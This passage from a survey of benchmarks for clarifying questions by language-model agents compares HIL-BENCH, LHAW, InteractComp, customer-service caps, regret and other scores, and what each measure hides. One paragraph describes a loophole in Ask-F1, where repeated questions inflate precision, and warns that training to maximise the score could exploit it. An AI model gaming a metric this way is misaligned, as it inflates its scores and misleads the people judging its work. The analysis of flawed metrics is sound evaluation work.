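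Margatina and Aletras argue that simulations of active learning might give a *lower* bound on how well the methods work on real data. Their argument is about choosing training examples, so it doesn't directly apply to a system that asks for help with a case. But it does show that perfect labels alone don't necessarily make a simulation optimistic, because the choice of data also affects the result.

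When the upper bound holds, it applies to each system separately, so it can't be used to rank them. A system that reaches 94% with an oracle may still do better with people than one that reaches 96%, because it may ask clearer questions or be less easily misled by wrong replies.

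## Tests of whether language-model agents ask

In a newer kind of test, a language-model agent gets a task with information missing. It has to notice the gap without an oracle pointing it out, ask about it, and use the reply to finish the task.

### Three scores for one task

Researchers start with a task that models can already solve and remove information that the solution depends on. They give the agent a tool for asking questions, which a simulated user or a simpler program answers. They then compare the agent's scores when it cannot ask questions (*N*), when it can (*A*), and when it has the full information (*F*).

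A low *N* shows that guessing is not enough, and a high *F* shows that the task is not too hard for the agent. The share of the gap that asking closes is

(*A* − *N*)/(*F* − *N*).

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two details from each of 100 tasks that require an agent to use software tools. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47% of them without asking and 78% with a tool for asking questions, compared with 100% of the original tasks. Asking therefore closed 58% of the 53-point gap.

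The results of these tests depend heavily on what the researchers remove from the question and how the answerer replies. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 search questions built around pairs of similar things, one much better known than the other. One question describes a team sport in which players hit a fast projectile and the other side tries to intercept it. The description fits baseball, but the answer is Hornussen, in which players hit a puck with a long wooden rod. The puck and the rod appear only in a hidden list of facts held by a simulated user, who can reply "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

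On these questions, GPT-5 was right 9.5% of the time with web search alone, 13.7% when it could also ask, and 67.9% when it had the hidden facts from the start. Asking closed only 7% of the gap between search alone and having the facts. The paper's headline comparison is between GPT-5's 13.73% and the 71.50% scored by a different model, OpenAI's o3. Asking helped so little partly because of the format. The full-information condition provides a paragraph of facts, while a yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit, so no agent could close the whole gap with one or two questions.

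### Gaps that appear only during the work

In many tests, a careful reader could tell from the request alone that information is missing. Elfeki and colleagues designed HIL-BENCH so that most gaps, like the missing threshold in the pit-stop example, become apparent only after the agent has started the task.

The benchmark has 300 tasks, half of them coding and half database queries. Trained annotators put three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in all. In 42% of the gaps a necessary detail is missing, in 36% the request has several valid readings, and in 22% two pieces of information contradict each other. Every gap has one exact answer, which the agent can't find in its files or reasonably guess. The rules exclude conventional values, such as three retries after a failed connection, because an experienced programmer would guess them correctly without asking.

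To check that the gaps emerge during the work, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the asking tool but no access to the databases. It resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. A test that allowed questions only at the start would therefore miss most of what HIL-BENCH measures.

The answerer is a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. It compares each question with the stored list of gaps and releases the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". A question that is too broad gets no information, and a question about two gaps gets an answer to one at most. Compared with human labels, Llama's judgements had 97% precision and 91% recall, so it rejects some good questions.

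Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models almost never solved it without asking (at most 5% of the time) and at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time with all the answers supplied. This selection makes *N* close to zero. The benchmark can measure how well agents ask when they must, but not how often ordinary requests call for a question.

### Ask-F1

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, which would be slower for the user than doing the job alone. Elfeki and colleagues therefore score the questions as well as the finished work. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and *recall* is the share of gaps that it resolves. *Ask-F1* is their harmonic mean:

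Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, 46 of which are irrelevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8/0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so high recall cannot make up for asking many irrelevant questions.

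These are the results for four models. An agent had three attempts at each task, and one success was enough.

| Task and model | Full information | With asking tool | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 1.0 | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 1.7 | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 6.6 | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
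| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Coding, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 1.5 | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 2.7 | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Coding, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |

The pass rates are so low partly because an agent must resolve every gap to complete a task. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap, it resolves all four gaps in a typical database task in only 14% of attempts.

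The number of gaps also sets a minimum question budget. Each question can fill at most one gap, and every task has at least three, so an agent that solved 90% of the tasks in a single attempt would need at least 2.7 questions per task on average. GPT-5.3-Codex asked one question per database task. These tasks have four gaps on average, so better wording alone could not have gotten it all the missing information.

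Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite problem on the coding tasks. It asked more questions than there were gaps, but only about a quarter of its questions were relevant. It had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models and the highest pass rate. The difference in pass rate is small (about 14 solved tasks out of 150, against two for GPT-5.4), but it shows that Ask-F1 can't replace accuracy. A user with a target to meet needs to know which agent can reach it, and then how many questions that takes. Ask-F1 merges the two and weights precision and recall equally, however much a question burdens the user.

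Ask-F1 also doesn't penalize repeated questions, because a question counts as relevant if it targets any gap, even one the agent has already resolved. If the 46 irrelevant questions in the example above had been repeats about the same four gaps, precision would have risen to 100% and Ask-F1 to 89%, the same score as an agent that asked four good questions and stopped.

The models in the table don't seem to have benefited from this loophole. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per task, of which 54.3%, or about 2.4, were relevant. It resolved 61.2% of the four gaps per task, also about 2.4. The two figures agree almost as closely in the other seven rows, so repeated questions must have been rare. But the loophole would matter if developers trained models to maximise Ask-F1. Elfeki and colleagues avoided it when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to ask better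 questions, because their training reward deducted points for duplicates. After training on one kind of task, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks of both kinds. Counting each gap only once when calculating precision would close the loophole in the score too.

A more serious limitation is that every HIL-BENCH task is missing information. An agent that asked three questions about every request would therefore lose nothing for asking them when a request was complete. Measuring this kind of needless asking requires tasks that need no clarification.

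### Needless questions and gain per question

LHAW includes such tasks. To determine whether a deleted detail mattered, Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each shortened task rather than relying on anyone's judgement. The final set has 285 variants of tasks from three existing benchmarks. Agents never succeeded without the detail in 121 variants, had mixed results across runs in 94, and reliably worked out what was missing in 70, where asking would interrupt the user unnecessarily.

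This sorting depends on which agents did the trial runs. A stronger agent might work out a detail that those agents could not, so the labels will slowly go out of date.

The table shows results for the 100 tool-use tasks. Each task was run three times and counted as a success if any run succeeded. The last column is calculated from the published number of runs in which the agent asked questions and the average number of questions in those runs.

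| Model | No questions | With asking tool | Full information | Share of gap closed | Questions in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 100% | 58% | about 210 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 100% | 55% | about 480 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 100% | 48% | about 160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 87% | 67% | about 190 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 93% | 43% | about 140 |

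GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking, but GPT-5.2 used two and a half times as many questions. Pu and colleagues express this as *gain per question*, the rise in score divided by the number of questions, which is 0.07 for GPT-5.2 and 0.17 for Sonnet.

Gain per question is useful for comparing agents on the same test but less suited to comparing results across tests. On these tasks the divisor is the total number of questions in all 300 runs, so a test with twice as many tasks would halve the figure even if the agents behaved identically. The measure also favours agents that ask only when the benefit is obvious. On office tasks from the TheAgentCompany benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro had a gain per question of 0.24, the highest of any model on any of the three benchmarks, but it asked in only 18% of runs and its success rate rose by less than five points.

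The results on coding tasks show that small score differences can be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash's average partial-credit score was seven points higher when the asking tool was available, but it never used the tool on these tasks, so asking questions can't have caused the increase. GPT-5.2 gained 22 points and reached 91%, slightly above its full-information score of 88%. The comparison between those two scores is not exact, because the 100 variants come from 75 original tasks, some of which count more than once.

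### Too few questions or poor questions

An agent that fails to close the gap may ask too seldom or ask about the wrong things. Deng and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by changing how much GPT-5 had to ask. They first raised the limit on rounds, each of which was a search, a question or the final answer. On a sample of 50 search questions, raising the limit from 5 rounds to 20 increased the average number of clarification questions only from 1.14 to 1.90, and accuracy from 14% to 20%, which is three more correct answers.

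A further experiment required agents to ask a minimum number of questions before answering. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 20% to 40% when it had to ask at least eight, so it could evidently ask useful questions but stopped too soon when free to choose. The same requirement helped Claude Sonnet 4 a little and made GPT-4o mini worse. More questions help an agent only if it can ask useful ones and use the replies. When free to choose, GPT-4o mini already spent 74% of its rounds on questions but got only 7% of answers right.

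Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested the same two abilities with longer searches. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese. Each task is a chain of steps, one to three of which are ambiguous or contain a factual error. The other steps are clear, so the researchers could count needless questions as errors. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, finished 43.1% of the tasks, compared with 71.4% of the versions without the ambiguity. It asked an average of 0.84 questions per task, although the average task has 2.2 problems to ask about.

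Asking too seldom and asking badly were separate faults. Qwen3.6-Max asked 0.07 questions per task, but about 95% of those were on target. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, but a smaller share of its questions were on target. A reminder that the request might be ambiguous raised average accuracy across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions after the reminder but finished slightly fewer tasks.

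Agents got past 93.4% of the ambiguous steps when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed at once, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. Tao and colleagues conclude that repeated searching without asking is worse than a direct guess. The figures don't quite support this, because the agents chose when to search and probably searched longest on the hardest steps. The same objection applies, less strongly, to the advantage of asking. Agents may have asked mainly where the ambiguity was easy to see, and the reply there may have been especially helpful.

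Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, directly measured whether models can identify how much information a problem is missing. Their test suite, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For most of them, the researchers know the smallest number of facts, *k*, that guarantees an answer. Suppose an animal can swim and might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Learning whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers will always identify the animal, so *k* is 3, although the question about gills is enough if it is a shark.

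Models called an incomplete logic problem complete less than 1% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked the right set of facts more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or more than 20% when three were, and telling the models how many were missing helped only modestly. An agent with these faults will ask something and then stop early, much as GPT-5 did on InteractComp.

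A poor first question did much less harm. When a model's first question was not useful but its second was, it got enough information about as often as when its first was useful. In the medical problems, however, question order mattered, because one finding determines which test makes sense next. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they collected every fact.

MT-InfoSeek also measures *final sufficiency*, which the three-condition design does not. This score records whether the facts a model has collected determine the answer, whether or not it then answers correctly. It separates how well a model asks from lucky guessing and poor use of replies. Huang and colleagues note that on MediQ, an older test of medical questioning, one mid-sized model is right in 60% to 70% of cases before it asks anything. When they gave several models the same finished game of Twenty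 Questions, some identified the answer much more reliably than others.

### Newer models and stronger instructions

Most of these results come from models that newer ones have overtaken. By early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 had scored 79.7% on Elfeki and colleagues' HIL-BENCH leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3% and Grok 4.7 76.0%, each plus or minus about four points. GPT-6 Astra had scored 65.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the original four models, 38.3%. The main score is unlabeled, but its values are consistent with the percentage of the 300 tasks that each model solved.

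Models have therefore improved quickly in 2026, and the claim in *InteractComp* that they had hardly improved at asking in 15 months is out of date. How much they have improved is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 24% of the tasks in the original paper, less than on the leaderboard, while GPT-5.4 has almost the same score in both, so something about the runs must have changed for some models. Comparing models within the leaderboard is safer, although a ranking by pass rate doesn't show how many questions the leaders asked. The check that agents can't solve the tasks without asking used models from early 2026, and it should be repeated because newer models may guess better.

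High scores on HIL-BENCH may not carry over to other work. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested four frontier models on 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts. When facts were missing, the models' first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of the tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had every fact. The answerer also held similarly worded facts that made no difference to the best plan. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so their questions targeted the relevant facts only slightly better than chance.

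The instructions and software around a model can matter as much as the model. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HIL-BENCH tasks in commercial coding tools. GPT-5.5 solves about 30% of the tasks in the benchmark's standard set-up, but it solved 7% in OpenAI's Codex with default settings. When the researchers added a separate tool for asking questions and told the agent that it must ask or fail, the average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 and the pass rate rose to 53%. In Claude Code, the best set of instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded better when the researchers forbade it to infer missing details from the existing code, but this change did not help Codex.

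A score on such a test therefore depends on the model, software and instructions together. The jump to 53% also comes only from tasks with missing information, so Trinh and colleagues can't say how often an agent instructed to ask would bother someone whose request was already complete.

### From three scores to a budget

If an agent succeeds with full information and fails with the asking tool, it either did not get the missing information or did not use it. Researchers can conclude this from the three scores, at least for an answerer that replies as the simulated one does. (Real people reply differently, and Zhou measured by how much.) But researchers can learn little from the scores about how many questions a given accuracy requires, because most of these tests let the agent decide how much to ask. Each agent therefore provides only one point on the budget-accuracy curve, at the number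 of questions it chose to ask.

Raising the limit on questions does not produce the rest of the curve if the agent doesn't use the extra questions, as happened with GPT-5. Requiring questions does produce it, but also makes the agent ask when it has nothing useful to ask. Each additional point on the curve requires running all the tasks again, and a single coding task can take an agent hundreds of steps. Until recently there was also little to report, since an agent that solves 39% of tasks does not reach a 90% target and so has no interactions-to-target figure for it.

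Huang and colleagues come closest to measuring a full curve across interaction budgets. They tracked the share of conversations in which the model had enough information after each turn, and varied both the number of turns and the number of questions per turn. For the same total number of questions, models often learned more of what they needed when they spread the questions over more turns, because they could use each reply to choose the next question. Asking four questions in one batch therefore uses one interaction instead of four, but can yield less information.

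Pu and colleagues produced several points on a curve almost by accident when they varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. The descriptions ranged from a supervisor waiting to answer questions to a busy executive who should be disturbed only if the task would otherwise fail. The scores below are average partial credit on the 100 tool-use tasks.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Score |
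|---|---|---|
| Asking tool not available | 0 | 39.3% |
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% |
| Nothing | 186 | 62.6% |
| Working, but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Supervisor, waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |

The agent needed between 124 and 186 questions to reach a 60% target, or roughly one question in every two runs. The next 80 questions added only 2.3 points. The agent did not reach a 70% target under any instruction, although the same model scored 82.8% on the original tasks. Even with a supervisor available, it asked less than one question per run, though more than half of the tasks were missing two details.

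## Tests that limit or charge for questions

Researchers can trace more of a budget-accuracy curve by capping the number of questions per task or by deducting points from the score for each question. A cap of two stops an agent from asking a third question, however useful the answer would be. With deductions, the agent can ask as many questions as seem worth the lost points, so nobody knows in advance how many a user will face. Neither method guarantees that the agent will reach a target accuracy.

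### Caps of one, two or three questions

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight language models on 382 customer-service tasks in retail, airlines, telecom support and online shopping. A simulated user opened with a general goal and gave details only when asked. Depending on the test condition, the agents could ask no questions, up to one, two or three, or an unlimited number. The prompt stated the cap, and the test software blocked any questions beyond it and sent the agent a message to proceed with the information it had.

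The cap covers only questions that the agent chooses to ask. Exchanges that company policy requires, such as checking a customer's identity or getting a mandatory confirmation, are exempt unless the agent adds an optional question to the same message. This exemption is large, since without a cap the customer in an average session had to answer 3.4 required exchanges as well as 2.8 messages with optional questions. The cap counts messages rather than questions, and messages contained about two questions each on average. Under a cap of one, 64% of the messages bundled several questions, compared with 52.5% without a cap.

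To measure the burden on the user, the researchers give each optional message an *attention cost*:

1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10).

Here *r* is how easy the message is to read, from 0 to 20, and *v* is how valuable the question is, from 0 to 10. A language model assigns both scores without seeing the reply. A question has a high value only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent's tools can't retrieve it, the task requires it and the user can supply it. The charge for a message with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.4 units, and the charge for the worst possible message is 3. In one of the paper's examples, one agent asks a customer to confirm the only order they have, and another proposes a replacement that only the customer can approve. Both ask once, but the first question has a higher charge because it is avoidable.

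These are the averages over all models and domains. The reward is the benchmark's own task score, out of 100.

| Cap | Messages with questions | Attention cost | Reward | Share of the gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 0 | 0 | 35.4 | 0% |
| One | 0.84 | 1.19 | 42.3 | 49% |
| Two | 1.45 | 2.13 | 45.4 | 71% |
| Three | 1.90 | 2.84 | 46.6 | 80% |
| No cap | 2.84 | 4.42 | 49.4 | 100% |

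The caps cut attention use by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the reward. The reward figures make caps look better than they are, because the agents earned 35.4 points without asking anything. Asking added 14 points, and a cap of one lost half of them. The reduction in attention use shrinks to between 17% and 38% if each required exchange counts as one unit.

When the researchers told the agents to ask sparingly but did not enforce a limit, the cost fell by only 16%. Caps had a worse tradeoff in a separate test of web research, where the user held between 2 and 20 clues. Averaged over caps of one to eight, they reduced the cost by 16% but lowered the score from 32.7 to 29.6.

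Because the study varies the cap, we can read interactions-to-target from it. These are the rewards of GPT-6-Astra, the strongest model tested:

| Domain | No questions | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 70 | 80 | 87 | 88 | 88 |
| Telecom | 49 | 65 | 78 | 84 | 81 |
| Retail | 58 | 65 | 67 | 71 | 73 |
| Online shopping | 29 | 56 | 57 | 55 | 56 |

It needs one question in the airline domain and two in telecom to reach a target of 75. It misses that target in the other two domains even with no cap on questions, so a single budget for "customer service" would not be very informative.

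In online shopping, the agents' main fault was asking too few questions. The shopper's opening request left out about seven requirements on average, but agents without a cap asked only 1.3 times and learned less than a third of them. Telling the agents they could ask up to three questions raised the average demand on the shopper's attention by 10%, so a stated cap can evidently encourage agents to ask more.

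### What a unit of attention is worth

Whether a cap is worthwhile depends on how the user weighs interruptions against failures. The *break-even value* is the reward lost divided by the attention cost saved. For a cap of three, it is (49.4 − 46.6)/(4.42 − 2.84), or about 1.8 points per unit. This cap is better than unlimited questions only for users who would give up more than about 1.8 points of reward to avoid one unit of attention cost.

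At 1.8 points per unit, one completed task (100 points) is worth about 56 units. Messages averaged 1.56 units without a cap, so 56 units is about 36 messages. Someone who would rather answer 36 extra messages than have one more task fail is better off without the cap. A traveller changing a flight may well have that preference, but someone buying milk probably doesn't.

The same division works for each step in the table of averages. The first permitted question brings 5.8 points per unit, the second 3.3 and the third 1.7. A user who values a unit at 5 points should allow one question, and one who values it at 3 points should allow two. The best cap also depends on the model. With a unit valued at 3 points, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-6-Astra did best with a cap of three, two other models with two, and the remaining five with one. The best cap was higher for models that used questions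 well. In telecom without a cap, GPT-6-Astra gained 31.9 points from 1.6 messages with questions, while GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points from 5.7 such messages.

All this assumes that attention cost corresponds to something people feel. Two annotators read 60 pairs of conversations, each pair matched on number of questions, and judged which conversation in each pair was more tiring. When they had a preference, they picked the one with the higher attention cost 75% of the time (95% interval, 64% to 85%). Nearly all of this agreement came from the value score, which alone matched their choices 74% of the time. Readability alone matched only 57%, but the paired conversations differed little in readability, so the comparison was unlikely to detect an effect.

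This is decent evidence that the cost ranks conversations better than a count does, but weaker evidence about the size of a unit. The researchers chose pairs that differed by at least half a unit, and the annotators were reading someone else's conversation rather than answering questions themselves. The study doesn't show that a cost of 2 feels twice as bad as a cost of 1, so the break-even values are rough.

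An agent can also choose its questions more carefully under the same cap. In a further experiment, the agent kept a record of the user's replies and its own findings, and a second call to the same model used that record to approve, rewrite or block each draft question. This check lowered the attention cost by another 13% and the reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the low-value questions and only 5% of the high-value ones. Without the record, it removed low-value and high-value questions alike.

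In online shopping, the check wrongly treated the options on a product page as if the shopper had already chosen among them. For example, it blocked a question about waist size because the page listed the available sizes, even though the list didn't show which size the shopper wanted. When the researchers required a specific reason for every block, the average reward of three GPT models rose from 40.0 to 45.2.

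The benefit of the check also depended on which of two sets of instructions the simulated user had, and nobody knows which set makes the user more realistic. With a cap of one, the check raised GPT-6-Astra's reward by 11.7 points under the study's stricter instructions and lowered it by 2.5 points under the benchmarks' original ones.

### Regret

A price makes it possible to compare whole conversations on one scale. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, built RegretBench from ambiguous requests such as "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", which could refer to several forts. Each request comes with a hidden list of possible meanings and of the features that tell them apart, such as the country. The model can ask up to five questions in its own words before it answers. Its reward is

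*R* = *U* − *C* − *P*.

*U* is 1 if the model settles on the intended meaning and 0 otherwise. *C* is a charge proportional to the length of the text the model writes. *P* is the sum of penalties for faults such as asking questions that don't distinguish between any of the meanings, or asking more questions once the meaning is clear.

Some requests need more clarification than others, so the benchmark compares each model with a reference planner, a program that plans its questions using the hidden list of meanings and features, under the same charges. *Regret* is the planner's reward minus the model's. *Normalized regret* is regret divided by the difference between the planner's reward and that of the best immediate answer. A model scores 0 if it matches the planner and 1 if it only matches the best immediate answer.

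| Model | Success | Questions | Reward | Regret | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 5.23 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout succeed equally often, but Scout asks nearly twice as many questions and incurs more penalties. Its normalized regret is hardly better than that of a policy of answering immediately.

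K2-Think's regret is very high for a different reason, mainly that it wrote so much. It asked about twice as many questions as Scout, but its charge for text was 21 times as high (4.58 against 0.22). The benchmark doesn't charge for the user's replies, so the column of questions is a better guide to how often a model interrupts the user.

Regret also adds little information beyond reward. For nearly every model, reward and regret add up to about 0.996, which must be the planner's reward. Because this total barely varies, ranking the models by regret gives almost the same order as ranking them by reward. The planner is almost always right and loses almost no reward to question charges, perhaps because it picks questions from a list and doesn't have to write them.

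The tests with difficult users are more useful for setting a budget. When the simulated user sometimes gave contradictory replies, Llama 4 Maverick asked 2.5 questions instead of 1.6, and its success rate stayed at about 77%. Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.3 instead of 1.1, but its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. A budget based only on tests with cooperative users would have been too small for both models.

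### Asking when the answer is worth the price

In RegretBench, the charges enter the score after the conversation. A model can also weigh the price before it asks, by estimating the *value of information*, meaning how much the reply would improve the result. The rules in the theory section do this with known error rates, which a language model has to estimate for itself. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes a system called REVOIR that does so as follows:

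1. It lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight according to how well it fits the conversation.
2. It drafts several possible questions.
3. For each question, it simulates the user's replies, revises the weights and estimates how good its answer would then be.
4. It subtracts the price of the question and the reply, and asks only if the best question still comes out ahead of acting now.

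Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. A right answer is worth 1, and asking a question that settles the meaning deducts 0.1. If the answer to one meaning is useless for the other, answering now is worth 0.7 on average and asking first is worth 0.9, so the system should ask. If the answer to the likelier meaning is still worth 0.9 to a user who meant the other, answering now is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.97, so the system should not ask. A rule based on information gain would treat both cases the same, because the user's reply provides 0.88 bits in each.

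In experiments on ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, rules based on information gain or remaining uncertainty came close to REVOIR's accuracy when the first answer was final, but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. Raising the model's reasoning setting above a low level did not consistently improve its answers, and the model asked very few questions at those higher settings.

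The other test was a simulated kitchen, in which an agent had to prepare meals while respecting preferences the user had not mentioned, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of new users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even an agent that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR.

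That last result is odd, since an agent that always asks should have at least as much information. REVOIR probably did better because it could draw on examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it only matched the agent that always asked, but with an eleventh of the questions. This suggests that the ask rule reduced the number of questions and the examples improved accuracy.

A rule that weighs the penalty for each interaction suits users who can put a number on that penalty. With a small Llama model on the factual questions, REVOIR had the best score after deductions whenever each interaction deducted more than 0.008 of the score for a perfect answer, at least when the first answer was final. When interactions carried no penalty, another method was more accurate, so a user who must reach a target regardless of the penalty might choose differently.

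How well rules of this kind work also depends on what they estimate. In customer-service tests, Zhang and colleagues' adaptation of another value-of-information rule raised the attention cost by 4% and lowered the reward by 2 points. Under the same caps, with three GPT models, it earned 4.6 points less than a plain capped agent at equal cost. The adapted rule estimated how much a reply would raise the probability of the leading interpretation, much like the information-gain rule in the example above. Its estimates did not correlate with the judge's ratings of the questions. The researchers warn that these results reflect their adaptation and not the original method.

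### Folding accuracy and questions into one number

It is tempting to summarise a test with a single score that rises with accuracy and falls with the number of questions. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, propose one for simulated household robots that help the same person over several days and may ask what the person wants before acting. Their *Clarification Utility* is

accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

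A robot that is right 80% of the time and never asks questions scores 0.80. One that is right 99% of the time and asks one question every four steps scores 0.99/1.25, or 0.792. The first robot scores higher even though it makes 20 times as many mistakes and would miss a 95% accuracy target that the second would meet.

This formula penalizes questions heavily, especially for systems that are already accurate. Suppose a system has accuracy *a* without help, asks *r* questions per step, and a share *h* of those questions turn a wrong action into a right one. Its score is (*a* + *hr*)/(1 + *r*), which is higher than *a* only if *h* is greater than *a*. A system with 80% accuracy therefore raises its score by asking only if more than 80% of its questions correct a mistake, and a system with 95% accuracy only if more than 95% do. As the arithmetic of referral showed, a calibrated yes-or-no classifier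 can't expect more than half of its questions to coincide with errors, so by this score it should never ask.

The formula in effect penalizes a question nearly as much as a failure. This is far from the break-even rate in the customer-service tests, which was about 36 messages per completed task for a cap of three. He and colleagues acknowledge that their score penalizes every question equally, and they also plot accuracy against the rate of asking. In their results, one method had high utility on several later days but lower average accuracy than the best methods.

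Ask-F1 and gain per question, discussed earlier, can't show whether a system meets a target either. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests coding agents on instructions with missing details and reports the *Average Turns to Clarify*, the average turn on which the agent obtained each detail. This average leaves out details the agent never obtained, so an agent that gets one of four details on the first turn and gives up scores a perfect 1, while an agent that gets all four on successive turns scores 2.5. The benchmark also reports the share of details obtained, and the two measures have to be read together. It offers a score that combines them, but this again raises the difficulty of deciding how much recall a turn is worth.

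*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the correctness of the final code separately from the amount of correction the agent needed. It turned 109 real coding sessions into tests in which a simulated user watches the agent's work and steps in when it goes wrong. Its *User Correction* measure counts explicit corrections and gives softer nudges a lower weight. Because the two scores are separate, a reader with a correctness target can first discard the agents that miss it and then compare how much correction the others needed. Stronger agents generally did better on both measures.

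### Missed questions and needless ones

If accuracy refers to the decision whether to ask, it can combine cases that a user would want to keep separate. *CLARA* (Shukla, Tib and Garg, 2026) studies questions put to a cancer database, such as how common mutations of a certain gene are in lung cancer. The question might cover every mutation that alters the protein or only those that cut it short. The system runs the query both ways and asks the user only if the results differ by more than 5 percentage points or by more than 10% in relative terms. Of 330 pairs of queries, only 115 differed that much, so about two-thirds of the ambiguities did not need a question.

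The researchers then tested CLARA on 120 questions, half of which needed clarification. CLARA has to work out what is ambiguous before it can run the right pair of queries. It combines hand-written rules with a statistical classifier, and if neither gives a clear result, it asks the user. The researchers compared this approach with the classifier alone and with two trivial policies.

| System | Missed questions | Needless questions | Correct decisions |
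|---|---|---|---|
| CLARA | 0 | 13 | 89.2% |
| Classifier alone | 1 | 2 | 97.5% |
| Always ask | 0 | 60 | 50% |
| Never ask | 60 | 0 | 50% |

The last two rows have the same accuracy but are very different to use. The choice between the first two depends on how much worse a missed question is than a needless one. The classifier alone is more accurate, but in one case it gave an answer that depended on an unconfirmed reading. CLARA missed nothing but interrupted the user needlessly 13 times. If a missed question is as bad as *m* needless ones, CLARA's errors add up to 13 and the classifier's to *m* + 2, so CLARA is better only if *m* is above 11. A researcher about to publish the figure may well set *m* above 11, while someone browsing the database probably would not.

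However, the difference in missed questions comes from a single case. With no misses in 60, CLARA's true rate could still be as high as 6% (the upper end of the 95% interval). This test therefore cannot show whether either system misses fewer than 1% of the necessary questions.

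## Evidence from real people and deployed systems

Most of the agent tests described so far used simulated users. If real people answer less fully, an agent will need more interactions to reach the same accuracy, or will not reach it. Several studies from 2026 replaced the simulated users with people and measured the difference.

### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays that role. Each of its 165 airline and retail tasks gives the customer a goal, such as returning an item, which the agent has to meet by changing a database while following company policy. Three separate groups of people worked through the tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and the researchers then ran the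 same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It completed more when most of the general-purpose models played the user, and 77.8% with the most helpful of them. An agent could therefore pass a 75% target in simulation and miss it by about 11 points with people. With four models trained to imitate users, the agent's success fell below 63.6%. The researchers attributed this to those models' difficulty in following the role, not to greater realism.

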